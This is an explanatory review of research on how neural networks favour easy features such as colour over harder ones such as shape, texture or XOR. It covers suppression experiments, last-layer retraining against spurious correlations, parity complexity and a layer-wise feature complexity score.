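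Another analysis also suggests that texture was the hardest task. Hermann and Lampinen measured how differently a layer responded to each pair of images, then correlated these differences between two networks. The correlation is high if both networks treat the same images as similar. It averaged 0.624 for pairs of networks trained on shape, 0.619 for pairs of untrained networks, and only 0.408 for pairs trained on texture. Networks that learned texture seem to differ more from one another in how they represent the images.

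Networks trained on different features resembled each other less than they resembled an untrained network. Training on colour and training on texture evidently move a network's activations in different directions, which helps explain why learning one feature can make another harder to decode.

### Two equally good features

In the next experiment, two features each predicted the label perfectly, while the third varied independently. For example, every triangle might be red and every trapezoid orange, so a network could classify every training image correctly by learning shape, colour or both. The training sets had 4,900 images, the number in the full pool when there are seven matched pairs, seven values of the third feature and 100 versions of each combination.

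The researchers then fitted probes on images in which the features were uncorrelated. On the training images, a probe for shape could have succeeded by using colour alone. The table shows which feature was more decodable from the trained network, and where the other was less decodable than before training.

| Features that predict the label | Network | More decodable | Reported suppression of the other |
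|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | AlexNet | Colour | Shape, at pool3 and fc6 |
| Shape and colour | ResNet-50 | Colour | Shape, after the final pooling |
| Shape and texture | AlexNet | Shape | Texture, at pool3 |
| Shape and texture | ResNet-50 | Shape | None reported |

In each case the network favoured the feature that had been easier to decode before training. It could also partly lose a feature that was enough on its own to label every image correctly. A likely reason is that once the network can label the training images by colour, its errors are small, so further training does little to teach it shape as well.

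The preference for shape over texture is the important test of whether networks favour the feature that needs the fewest layers. If they did, and if local features needed fewer layers than global ones, they would have preferred texture, which can be identified from a smaller patch of the image. They preferred shape, which was easier to decode from the upper layers of the untrained network.

But the evidence for that prediction is narrow. The experiment covered only two of the three possible pairs of features, leaving out the pairing of colour with texture. If each pair were equally likely to come out either way, both would match the untrained order one time in four. The agreement between AlexNet and ResNet-50 adds some support, but both networks were given the same shapes, textures and colours, so any peculiarity of the images would affect both.

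The reviewers of Hermann and Lampinen disagreed about whether the design was sound. One argued that the results were predictable, because colour, shape and texture tasks differ in difficulty and learning algorithms are known to prefer simple functions. Another replied that ease of learning was one of the factors under study, so the features had to differ in difficulty. A third defended the paper but wanted another condition in which two equally easy features predict the label. The meta-reviewer judged the paper good overall, but listed uncontrolled difficulty and doubtful transfer to real-world settings as unaddressed concerns.

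The researchers measured decodability before training and the preference afterwards, so the objection about difficulty does not make the result circular. It does limit the explanation, because colour, shape and texture differ in many ways besides their untrained decodability, and the network could be responding to any of those differences. The missing condition would help to show how much predictivity matters when neither feature is easier to decode before training.

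### Features that agree some of the time

Hermann and Lampinen also varied how often a non-target feature agreed with the target, which always predicted the label perfectly. For example, if the target is shape and triangles are matched with red, a match probability of 0.5 means that half of the triangles are red and the rest are spread evenly over the other colours. The researchers tried probabilities from 0.1, which means no correlation when the feature has ten values, to 0.9.

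As the correlated feature became a better guide to the label, its decodability stayed at or below the untrained level, and the amount of suppression hardly changed until the match probability was very high. A feature that agreed with the label in 70% of images was suppressed about as much as an irrelevant one. At a match probability of 0.9, the feature was slightly enhanced. ResNet-50 showed a similar pattern after its final pooling step.

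The flat part of this result makes sense if the network learns the target well. Let Y be the label, T the target and C the correlated feature. The label is the target's value, so once T is known, C adds nothing:

I(Y; C | T) = 0.

This holds at every match probability, so a network that has learned T gains nothing by also using C, whether the two agree 50% or 90% of the time.

The slight enhancement at 0.9 needs another explanation. It may be left over from early training, when the network has not yet learned the target but could classify most images correctly by following the correlated feature. This is a conjecture, and the effect is small enough that differences in how the researchers probed trained and untrained networks could contribute to it.

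The results at 0.9 and 1.0 do not belong on the same curve. Below 1.0, only the target feature predicts every label correctly. At 1.0, both features do, so the network can learn the easier one and neglect the other without making more errors.

### Why texture came last

The receptive-field calculation for AlexNet implies that texture could appear in an earlier layer than shape, yet texture was the hardest feature to decode at pool3. These findings are compatible because the calculation concerns the first layer where a feature could appear, while the probes start after the fifth convolution. Texture might be decodable in the early layers of an untrained AlexNet and fade before pool3. Probes on conv1 to conv5 would show whether this happens.

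None of the possible reasons for such fading has been tested on these networks. One is the loss of fine detail. AlexNet's strides multiply to 32 by pool3, so neighbouring positions there are 32 pixels apart in the image. A 128-pixel shape covers about four positions in each direction, which may be enough for a rough outline. A texture pattern can repeat several times between neighbouring positions, and it survives only if some channel responds to it more strongly than to the other textures, which random kernels are not tuned to do.

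A reviewer of Hermann and Lampinen's paper made a related point about spatial frequency, which is how rapidly brightness or colour varies across an image. Texture depends on higher frequencies than shape, and both depend on higher frequencies than colour, so blurring an image would damage its texture and shape but leave its colour recognisable. The reviewer thought this probably explained part of the pattern. Hermann and Lampinen agreed that spatial frequency was related to their features but did not consider it equivalent to them.

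Max pooling may also contribute, because it discards the exact position of a response within its window. Two textures with the same marks in different arrangements could then produce similar activations. Shape would be affected less, because a probe on the flattened pool3 activations can still use the position of each response on the 6 × 6 grid.

Rotation is a weaker explanation for the gap. A striped texture excites different kernels when turned 40 degrees left than when turned 40 degrees right, and random kernels are not rotated copies of one another. The probe therefore has to learn the various angles from about 490 training images per texture. But the shapes rotate over the same range, so rotation can explain the gap only if it disrupts textures more than outlines.

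The Navon letters are evidence against explaining the Trifeature texture result by fine detail alone. The small letters are the texture in these images, and they also rotate independently, yet probes identify them correctly from an untrained pool3 more than 60% of the time. Fine patterns can apparently survive five random convolutions, unless the small letters were much coarser than the Trifeature textures. The ten Trifeature textures may just have been hard to tell apart.

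The reviewer who objected to the uncontrolled difficulty gave a reason of this kind, based on computer vision before deep learning. Colour could be read from pixel values, whereas recognising shape required tolerance for changes such as rotation, and recognising texture required statistics of the pattern or an analysis of its frequencies. So a texture can be local and still take considerable computation to recognise.

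A linear kernel's response, averaged over every position in a large patch of texture, equals the sum of the kernel's weights times the mean brightness. Two textures with the same mean brightness therefore give the same average, however different their patterns. The averages can differ only after a nonlinear step such as a ReLU, and which differences emerge depends on the kernels. A small receptive field limits how far apart the relevant pixels can be, but their relationship can still be complicated.

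The narrowed fully connected layers do not seem to have hurt performance, though one reviewer suspected they had. In initial experiments with the standard widths, Hermann and Lampinen found somewhat worse validation accuracy for texture and about the same for shape and colour.

### Does the order hold elsewhere?

One reviewer of Hermann and Lampinen's paper worried that the preference for shape over texture contradicted the texture bias of ImageNet networks, which might mean that the synthetic tasks were too simple. Part of the contradiction disappears once we distinguish what probes can decode from what the network uses to classify images. In an AlexNet trained on photographs, probes also decoded shape better than texture in the convolutional layers, although the network classified images by texture more often. ResNet-50 is harder to reconcile, because after ImageNet training even probes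 decoded texture better than shape in its last block.

The training images probably account for much of the difference. When Hermann and colleagues trained networks from scratch on Navon letters, AlexNet learned the large letters from fewer images and in fewer passes than the small ones. They concluded that texture bias seems to come from training on ImageNet rather than from the networks' built-in biases. The Trifeature experiments also did not use random cropping, which increases texture bias in ImageNet networks.

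Colour's top ranking is even less likely to hold for photographs. Burgert and colleagues damaged two features of an image at a time to test how well networks did with the third. The networks kept the most accuracy with shape alone, less with texture alone and almost none with colour alone. In Trifeature, colour predicted the label perfectly whenever it competed with shape, but a photograph's colours rarely identify the object so reliably.

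Even on Trifeature, the order of shape and texture can reverse. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, trained ResNet-18s on these images without labels. In contrastive learning, the network receives two altered copies of the same image and learns to give them similar outputs, while keeping the outputs for other images different. If v and v⁺ are the outputs for the two copies and v₁⁻, v₂⁻ and so on are those for other images, the loss is

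−log [ exp(v · v⁺/τ) / (exp(v · v⁺/τ) + Σ exp(v · vᵢ⁻/τ)) ].

The temperature τ controls how much weight falls on the other images that look most like the first. At a high temperature the task is easy, and the networks represented colour well but shape and texture poorly. At a low temperature, where the network has to distinguish similar images, they represented shape and texture better and colour worse. Colour was also highly decodable from a randomly initialised ResNet-18, as it had been from the larger networks. Texture was always more decodable than shape.

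Cropping is a plausible reason for this reversal, because crops damage outlines more than textures, as they do in ImageNet training. Robinson and colleagues removed only the colour changes from the standard alterations for this kind of training. They kept the rest, including random crops, both in training and when fitting the linear classifiers. They also split the 100,000 images at random, so their classifiers were not tested on unfamiliar values of the other features. With so many differences, their result cannot show which one matters, but it does rule out a fixed ranking for these ten shapes and ten textures.

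A later study by the original researchers complicates the ranking further. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report the colour, texture and shape of objects in new synthetic images, all at the same time. They then measured how much of a layer's variation each feature accounted for. If φ is a layer's activations with their average subtracted, f is the feature's value and W holds the weights of a linear regression, the share is

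R² = 1 − E‖W f − φ‖² / E‖φ‖².

This predicts the activations from the feature, the reverse of what a probe does. Two features can both be perfectly decodable and still have very different shares.

At the final pooling layer of ordinary convolutional networks, colour had by far the largest share. In ResNets, shape did, although colour was still the quickest feature to learn and shape the slowest. Texture had been the hardest feature in the earlier Trifeature experiments, so the new images also changed the order of difficulty. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that residual connections may favour features that draw on large areas of the image. But adding residual connections to fully connected networks trained on binary inputs did not shift the balance between easy and hard features.

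The preference for shape in ResNets was not stable either. When images contained three objects, and the network had to make two-way classifications of one object and compare the other two, colour and texture had larger shares than shape in both kinds of network. Follow-up experiments suggested that the smaller number of classes and the extra objects could each have contributed. The number of layers did not change, so the reversal must have come from the images and the task.

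## When an easy feature suppresses a harder one

In the image experiments, nobody controlled how many layers a network needs to compute colour, texture or shape, so the results cannot show whether networks favour a feature because it is shallow. Hermann and Lampinen also ran an experiment in which they defined difficulty by depth, but they used bit strings instead of images and fully connected networks instead of convolutional ones. These networks came to rely on the shallow feature even when the deeper one predicted the label better. Later studies have often found the harder feature intact in networks that rely on an easy one, so suppression seems to depend on training conditions.

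### A shallow and a deep feature in binary vectors

Each input has 32 bits. The first 16 carry a feature that a single linear layer can extract. The other 16 carry a second feature, the XOR of two of those 16 bits, which takes at least one hidden layer to compute.

To make an example, the researchers chose a label and then a value for each feature. The XOR feature matched the label 90% of the time, and the linear feature matched it 50% to 100% of the time, depending on the dataset. They then drew each group of 16 bits at random from the combinations that give the chosen value, so the two features mismatch the label independently.

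The networks had four hidden layers, of 256, 128, 64 and 64 units, and trained on 256 examples. Four hidden layers are more than enough for XOR. Hermann and Lampinen measured how much a network relied on one feature by testing the network on examples in which the other feature was useless.

When the linear feature predicted the label poorly, the networks relied on XOR. As the linear feature became more predictive, they relied on it more and on XOR less. They already relied more on the linear feature when it was 80% predictive and XOR was 90% predictive. The exact point at which they switched is uncertain because there were only five runs per setting.

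This preference costs accuracy, because a network that followed only the linear feature would be right on 80% of new examples, compared with 90% for XOR. Nor does the linear feature make XOR redundant. In the Trifeature experiments with a perfectly predictive target, a second feature added no information about the label. Here, if Y is the label, E the linear feature at 80% and D the XOR feature,

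I(Y; D | E) = H(Y | E) − H(Y | E, D) ≈ 0.72 − 0.36 = 0.36 bits per example,

where H is the remaining uncertainty about the label. XOR is worth 0.53 bits on its own, so about two-thirds of its value remains after the network has learned the linear feature.

The training set was also large enough, in principle, to reveal XOR. Sixteen bits make 120 pairs. Over 256 examples, the XOR of a wrong pair matches the label about 50% of the time, give or take 3 percentage points, so the right pair would stand out clearly at 90%. But gradient descent adjusts weights in whatever direction reduces the errors, rather than searching through pairs. Neither of the two bits correlates with the label by itself, so gradient descent has little signal to use at the start.

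### What the probes decoded

Hermann and Lampinen fitted their probes to the last hidden layer. Before training, the probes decoded the linear feature with about 75% accuracy and XOR no better than chance (50%). A linear classifier could read the linear feature perfectly from the raw input, so the four random layers had made it harder to decode.

The researchers tracked training in networks where the linear feature matched the label 65% of the time. Early on, the feature's decodability and the networks' reliance on it rose sharply. Both declined as the networks learned XOR, although the linear feature stayed above chance. Even then, XOR accuracy remained below 80% in both the probes and the tests of reliance.

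Across the datasets, probes decoded the linear feature fairly well even when it was useless for predicting the label, but they decoded the XOR feature reliably only from networks that used it.

A linear probe could miss XOR if the layer still held the two bits but had not combined them. To check for this, Hermann and Lampinen fitted decoders with a hidden layer of 64 units to a larger set of 2,048 examples. These decoders could compute XOR from its bits, yet they did only slightly better than linear ones fitted to the same examples. Networks that neglected XOR evidently did not keep it in a form that a small nonlinear decoder could easily recover.

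Probes could still recover a single input bit from the layer with about 80% accuracy, even when the feature it belonged to did not predict the label. A decoder that recovered both XOR bits at that rate, with independent errors, would get their XOR right only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Partial loss of the bits may therefore explain some of the nonlinear decoders' failure.

Hermann and Lampinen describe XOR as suppressed by the easier feature. In their image experiments, suppressed features became less decodable than they had been in the untrained network. XOR was already at chance before training, so its decodability could not fall. Instead, the easier feature kept the network from learning XOR.

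The experiment is the most direct evidence so far that networks are biased towards shallow features, but the two features differ in more than depth. XOR also depends on a combination of bits that are uninformative separately, which might make it hard for a network to learn however many layers the computation takes.

### Networks that keep the harder feature

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) investigated whether networks that rely on an easy feature have also learned the harder one. They distinguished the core feature, which defines the correct label, from a spurious feature, which tends to agree with the label in the training data.

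One of their datasets, Waterbirds, combines photographs of water birds and land birds with backgrounds of water or land. The bird is the core feature and the background is the spurious one. In the standard version, 240 of the 4,795 training images (5%) show a bird on the wrong kind of background.

Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on versions of a bird dataset that differed in how often the background matched the bird. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the network classified least accurately. They then replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey.

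| Matching backgrounds in training | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

All three networks recognised the birds about equally well when the background was not misleading. The network trained only on matching backgrounds relied on them heavily, but it could still tell the birds apart. However, the networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many kinds of bird, so they may have kept this ability from that training.

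The networks trained on the Dominoes datasets avoid that problem because they started from random weights. The top half of each image shows the easy feature, a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half shows the harder feature, which is a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck, depending on the dataset. The bottom half always determined the label, and the top half agreed with that label in 95%, 99% or 100% of training images.

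At 100% agreement, worst-group accuracy was 0%, because the networks classified images by the top half whenever the halves conflicted. Kirichenko and colleagues then fitted linear classifiers to the last convolutional layer, using images in which the halves were uncorrelated. These classifiers identified the harder digits and the clothes with high accuracy. They were less accurate on cars and trucks at 100% agreement, but at 99% and 95% they identified even these almost as well as a network trained on the bottom half alone.

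In 2020, Shah and colleagues used the combination of digits and vehicles to show that networks can depend entirely on the simplest feature. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) states that larger networks, regularisation, adversarial training and ensembles did not change this. It reports finding networks that use the vehicles, by treating the top ranks in a spectral analysis as the most important features. If so, such networks can represent the vehicles, and they usually fail to use them because of the solutions that training favours.

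### Retraining only the last layer

If a network has learned the core feature but gives it too little weight, changing the last layer should be enough to correct its answers. Kirichenko and colleagues froze everything below the last layer and fitted a new last layer to a small set with equal numbers of images from each group. The new layer is a linear probe for the original labels, fitted to data in which the spurious feature no longer helps predict them.

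On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. On CelebA, where the task is to identify blond hair and the spurious feature is gender, it rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. Accuracy weighted by each group's share of the training data fell by about four points on both datasets, because the spurious feature usually agrees with the label and is therefore useful on typical images.

In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why this retraining works. They found that the gain came mainly from a better balance of groups in the new images used for retraining. When those images were as unbalanced as the training set, retraining brought no improvement. Their experiments did not support their initial hypothesis that ordinary training collapses each class's activations to a single point and that retraining on new images corrects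 the resulting bias. A last layer fitted to the same frozen activations can therefore rely on either feature, depending on the data used to fit it.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied last-layer retraining to medical data. They found that it could improve accuracy on the worst-performing groups, but the classifiers remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

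Retraining only the last layer also had a limited effect on texture bias. Kirichenko and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and retrained its last layer on a version of ImageNet repainted in the styles of paintings. Its shape bias rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, about a fifth of the gain from training the whole network on the repainted images, which gave 81.4%. This may be partly because the last layer receives activations after the final pooling step, where shape is less decodable than before pooling.

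### Why a perfect correlation is different

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) studied how the complexity of a spurious feature affects the learning of a core one. Their main experiments use parities. The parity of k bits, each 1 or −1, is their product, and XOR is essentially the case k = 2.

The networks learned the four-bit parity much sooner than the ten-bit one, but depth cannot explain why some of these parities are harder than others. A parity of k bits depends only on how many of them are −1, and therefore on their sum. One hidden layer of k + 1 ReLU units, each switching on at a different value of the sum, can compute it. The ten-bit parity therefore needs more units than the four-bit one, but no more layers.

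Qiu and colleagues trace the difference to the gradient. At the start of training, the gradient signal for a parity shrinks by a factor of roughly √n for each bit added to the parity, where n is the input length. The simpler parity stands out more from the irrelevant bits, so the network learns it first. This notion of ease predicts what a network learns without referring to the number of layers.

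Learning the simpler parity then slows down the harder one. Suppose the spurious feature matches the label with probability λ, and the part of the network that has learned it gives the best possible estimate based on that feature alone. In a share λ of the examples, the network gives the right label a probability of λ, leaving an error of 1 − λ. In the other 1 − λ, it gives the right label a probability of 1 − λ, leaving an error of λ. The average error is

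λ(1 − λ) + (1 − λ)λ = 2λ(1 − λ).

A network that knew nothing would have an average error of ½. Since these errors drive further learning, the signal for the core feature falls to 4λ(1 − λ) of its normal strength:

| Agreement of the spurious feature with the label | Remaining signal for the core feature |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 90% | 36% |
| 99% | 4% |
| 100% | 0% |

Under this idealised account, the network learns the core feature more slowly as the correlation rises, but stops learning it only when the correlation is perfect. In the experiments, the correlation made little difference until about 80%, after which the time needed to learn the core feature rose steeply. With a steady supply of new examples, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly even at 99%.

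This fits the Dominoes results, where classifiers recovered the vehicles well at 99% agreement but not at 100%. It also helps explain suppression in the Trifeature networks when two features predicted the label equally well. It does not explain why the harder digits and the clothes remained decodable at 100%. A network may learn some of a moderately hard feature before the easy one removes the signal, or the feature may already be decodable from random layers.

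### The amount of training data

The same factor applies to Hermann and Lampinen's binary vectors, at least for units that read only the XOR bits, because the two features mismatch the label independently of each other. When the linear feature matches the label 80% of the time, the signal for XOR falls only to 64% of its normal strength. This would delay learning XOR but should not prevent it indefinitely.

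The small training set is a likely reason the networks still preferred the linear feature. About 51 of the 256 examples contradict it. A large network that sees the same examples repeatedly can memorise those 51, and once its training errors are small, little signal remains for learning XOR. Memorising would not help if the network kept seeing new examples. Qiu and colleagues also found that using a fixed dataset made a difference in their setting. Even with 20,000 examples, many networks failed to learn the core parity well, and the outcome depended heavily on the initial weights.

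XOR also doesn't predict every label in Hermann and Lampinen's data, so a network that learned it would still have to memorise the exceptions. In the usual benchmark, the core feature predicts every training label, while the spurious feature gets some wrong. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) describes this as one of the most canonical cases. A network trained on such data gains more from replacing the easy feature with the hard one.

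*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers a general explanation of why the amount of data matters. It treats learning as compression, which means minimising the bits needed to describe a rule plus the bits needed to describe the labels given that rule. A complex rule reduces this total only if it saves more bits on the labels than its longer description adds, and that saving grows with the number of examples.

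In the binary vectors, XOR saves about 0.25 bits per example compared with the linear feature at 80%. This comes to about 65 bits over 256 examples, so on this theory a network should use XOR instead of the linear feature only if XOR takes fewer than 65 extra bits to describe. With 2,560 examples the limit would be 650 bits. The actual number of extra bits such a network needs is unknown, but the calculation shows how more data could change which feature it uses without changing the depth of either.

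More data does not always favour the better feature. Marty and colleagues also identify cases where limiting the data keeps a network from learning complex but unreliable cues. On a partly synthetic benchmark, their networks selected features in the same order as an ideal compressor.

### Pretraining, width and order of learning

Previous training can make a hard feature available before it has to compete with an easy one. Qiu and colleagues found that networks starting from ImageNet weights were much more robust to spurious features of varying complexity and strength than networks starting from random weights. On Waterbirds, the networks that started from random weights failed to learn the core feature. The success of last-layer retraining on that dataset therefore shows that an easy feature need not destroy features a network has already learned, but it is weaker evidence about whether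 the network could have learned the hard feature alongside the easy one.

Narrow layers may increase suppression. In Qiu and colleagues' networks, units that learned the spurious parity mostly kept encoding it, while other units gradually learned the core parity. Their analysis suggests that a small network could run out of units for the core feature. The same shortage could have contributed to suppression in the narrowed fully connected layers of the Trifeature AlexNets.

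The larger networks that Qiu and colleagues examined could represent both features. On Waterbirds, a last layer refitted to recognise the bird gave substantial weight to 135 units, and one refitted to recognise the background gave substantial weight to 72, with only six units in common. This separation explains how a new last layer can rely less on one feature without losing the other.

The harder feature can also displace the easier one. A spurious parity that matched the label only about 60% of the time became less decodable as the network learned the core parity, while one that matched much more often remained decodable throughout. This agrees with Hermann and Lampinen's training curve for the linear feature at 65%. Which feature appears to suppress the other could therefore depend on when training stops.

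Easy features are not always competitors. Qiu and colleagues also trained networks on staircase functions, which are based on sums such as

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

In a staircase function, the first term is linear and each later term multiplies the previous one by another bit, so learning one term helps a network learn the next. Networks learn these functions far more easily than parities of the same number of bits. Learning Hermann and Lampinen's linear feature doesn't help a network learn their XOR feature in this way, because the two features use different bits.

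*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) tested the effect of removing simple linear features from the data. Learning became harder in all the architectures tested, and widening the networks beyond about 500 to 1,000 units did not help. The result is compatible with simple features being steps towards complex ones, but removing them also takes away information that is useful in itself.

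The order of tasks can also matter. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, found that a bias towards simple rules accompanied compressed representations in neural networks. Teaching simple tasks before complex ones helped the networks overcome this compression, and helped more when they had already trained on simple tasks. Learning an easy rule first therefore does not necessarily hinder a network permanently from learning a harder one.

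### Lost from which layer, and compared with what?

Most of these studies looked for the harder feature near the end of the network. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, fitted linear classifiers to earlier layers too. They used images in which the correlations from training had changed, and chose the best layer on a separate set of such images.

In a ResNet trained on coloured digits, a probe on the best intermediate layer was 16.8 percentage points more accurate than one on the last layer. On a dataset of faces with several spurious features, the difference was 6.3 points. On Waterbirds, accuracy was almost the same, at 94.0% for the second-to-last layer and 93.9% for the last. Nonlinear probes gave similar results, as did a comparison that controlled for layer size.

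Some of the lost information is therefore still decodable a few layers earlier. The Trifeature AlexNets had the same pattern between pool3 and the fully connected layers. Hermann and Lampinen probed only the last hidden layer of the networks trained on binary vectors, so their results don't show whether any earlier layer computed XOR.

The effect is smaller on cue-conflict images. Uselis and Oh fitted classifiers to ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested them on cue-conflict images and silhouettes, where the best intermediate layer was about two points more accurate than the last. A classifier fitted this way to an earlier layer does little to correct texture bias, even though probes fitted to cue-conflict images can decode shape.

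The studies also use different baselines. Kirichenko and colleagues mainly compare the core feature's decodability with the accuracy of a network trained on that feature alone, to see whether enough of the feature remains to be useful. In their image experiments, Hermann and Lampinen compare a feature's decodability before and after training, to see whether training has reduced it. A feature whose decodability fell from 98% to 93% could count as suppressed by the second standard and still be decodable enough for last-layer retraining to work.

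With these differences in mind, the results look less contradictory:

| Experiment | Easy feature matches label | Hard feature matches label | Starting weights | Hard feature after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermann and Lampinen, binary vectors | 80% | 90% | Random | Less influential than the easy feature |
| Hermann and Lampinen, colour and shape in AlexNet | 100% | 100% | Random | Less decodable at pool3 than before training |
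| Kirichenko and colleagues, digits and clothes | 100% | 100% | Random | Highly decodable, but outweighed |
| Kirichenko and colleagues, digits and vehicles | 99% | 100% | Random | Almost as decodable as possible |
| Kirichenko and colleagues, Waterbirds | 95% | 100% | ImageNet | Highly decodable, but outweighed |
| Qiu and colleagues, parities with unlimited data | 99% | 100% | Random | Eventually learned perfectly |

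Kirichenko and colleagues accept that networks can suppress a predictive feature in constructed cases, but argue that in many practical cases the network learns the core feature well and gives it too little weight. Their evidence supports this for tasks with some counterexamples in the training data, especially when the network starts from useful weights. It offers less support when the dataset is small or the correlation is perfect, because the network may not have learned the core feature well enough for a new last layer to use.

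## Measuring how many layers a feature needs

The suppression experiments compared a few features chosen in advance. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, took 10,000 features from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and scored each by how well linear probes can decode it across the network's layers. Features that probes could decode from early layers on tended to matter more to the network's answers, which supports the idea that networks favour shallow features. But the score does not count layers, and a feature can score high without needing many of them.

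### Ten thousand features from one layer

Fel and colleagues trained the network for 90 passes through ImageNet, after which it classified 78.9% of the validation images correctly. They then looked for features in the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores. They use "feature" to mean a pattern in the network's activations, whether or not it matches a property that people have a name for.

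They could have counted each of the layer's 2,048 units as a feature. But networks seem to represent far more features than they have units, so one unit often responds to several unrelated things. To separate these, they used dictionary learning, which describes the activations for an image x as a weighted sum of fixed directions:

f(x) ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₖdₖ, with k = 10,000.

The directions d₁, d₂, … make up the dictionary and are the same for every image. The weights z₁, z₂, … differ from image to image, and each is the value of one feature. A weight of zero means the pattern is absent.

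The researchers fitted the dictionary by non-negative matrix factorisation, which allows no negative numbers in the directions or the weights. This suits activations that have passed through a ReLU. They made the dictionary large enough for ten directions for each of the 1,000 classes. They treated each of the 49 grid positions before pooling as a separate example, which turned 1.2 million training images into about 58 million examples. More than 99% of the network's predictions stayed the same when they replaced the activations with the weighted sums, so the dictionary leaves out little that affects the predictions.

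### V-information and the score K

The score uses V-information, the amount that a restricted set of decoders, V, can extract. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, H(z) is the average surprise, −log p(z), of the best decoder in V that has to predict z without any input, and H(z | h) is the same for the best decoder that receives the activations h. The V-information is the difference:

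I(h → z) = H(z) − H(z | h), with both terms restricted to decoders in V.

Fel and colleagues allow only decoders that make a linear guess at z and surround it with a normal distribution of variance ½. The surprise is then the squared error of the guess plus a constant. Without the activations, the best guess is the average of z, and its mean squared error is the variance, Var(z). With them, the best linear guess leaves an error of (1 − R²) · Var(z), where R² is the share of the variation that the guess recovers. Subtracting gives

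I(h → z) = Var(z) · R².

For a feature with a variance of 1, V-information is therefore just the R² of a linear probe, from 0 to 1. The complexity score K is 1 minus its average over the n layers:

K = 1 − (1/n) Σ I(hₗ → z).

A high K means a complex feature. One sentence in the paper reverses the scale, but the formula and the appendix are consistent with this definition. The table gives K for some invented features in a four-layer network.

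| Invented feature | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decodable throughout | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Decodable late | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Partly decodable throughout | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Fades and returns | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Appears and stays | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

K works as intended in the first two rows, but the others show the problem with averaging. A feature that emerges at the end can have the same K as one that gains nothing from extra layers. K also cannot distinguish a feature that appears at once and then fades from one that takes three layers to build. This is because K depends on both when a feature first appears and how long it persists, while computational depth concerns only when it first appears.

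The scale also depends on the variance. If Var(z) were 0.5, K would be at least 0.5 even if a probe could recover the feature perfectly from every layer. Fel and colleagues expect variances of about 1 because the data are centred and scaled. The scores they observed lay between 0 and 1, but they note that the formula does not guarantee this.

A linear probe may not score perfectly even at the penultimate layer. Requiring the weights to be non-negative makes the features a nonlinear function of the activations, and 2,048 activations cannot linearly determine 10,000 independent values. Some of a feature's complexity may therefore come from how the researchers extracted it.

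A further assumption is that every layer makes each feature as linearly decodable as it can. Fel and colleagues think this is reasonable because a classifier must make its classes linearly separable by the end. But the training loss directly encourages linear separability only at the last layer, so a network might compute a feature early and keep it in a form that a linear probe cannot decode until a later layer. K would then overestimate the feature's complexity, as Fel and colleagues acknowledge.

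### Which features are simple

Fel and colleagues grouped the 10,000 directions into 150 clusters and averaged K within each, using 20,000 validation images. They picked 30 clusters that covered the range of scores and generated images that strongly activate each one.

| Complexity | Examples of clusters |
|---|---|
| Low | Sky, sea, grass, lines, blurred backgrounds, watermarks |
| Medium | Poor image quality, parts of people, trademarks |
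| High | Ears, curves, whiskers, insect legs |

Colour features were found to be shallow, as expected. The results for texture and shape are harder to interpret, because nobody labelled the features as texture or shape. Grass and sea have a typical texture as well as a typical colour. The complex clusters are mostly parts of objects, so they do not show how many layers a whole outline needs. The researchers identified the clusters by eye and describe this part of the study as exploratory.

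Size alone does not explain which features are complex. Whiskers are among the most complex features here and lines are simple, even though a whisker is thin and a short piece of it looks much like any other line. Fel and colleagues connect this with the known difficulty networks have in following a thin path through an image.

The task may also influence which features appear late. Features related to animals were more complex than most, and Fel and colleagues suggest that this could be because ImageNet requires fine distinctions between animals. For example, a network might need fewer layers to recognise an ear than to tell two breeds of dog apart by their ears.

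The values of complex features also changed more when the researchers added random noise to the images, and these features were harder to recover when they masked some of the layer's units. But K had no clear relationship with whether a feature's direction involved one unit or many, so the number of units is a poor guide to a feature's complexity.

### The route through residual connections

ResNet-50's residual connections can carry a feature to the last layer without later blocks recomputing it. Fel and colleagues tested whether simple features reach the last layer this way by comparing the 100 features with the lowest K to the 100 with the highest.

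At every block, the researchers used centred kernel alignment to measure how well the activations carried by the residual connection, and those computed by the convolutions, matched the features' final values. This measure is high when two sets of activations treat the same pairs of images as similar. For the simple features, the residual connection already carried nearly all the information after the third block. For the complex ones, the match improved gradually for both sets.

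They repeated the analysis with V-information on a second ResNet-50, using a dictionary built from validation images, and found the same trend. Convolutions in the early blocks carried much of the information about simple features, and those in later blocks carried less. Even so, the convolutions carried more information about simple features than about complex ones.

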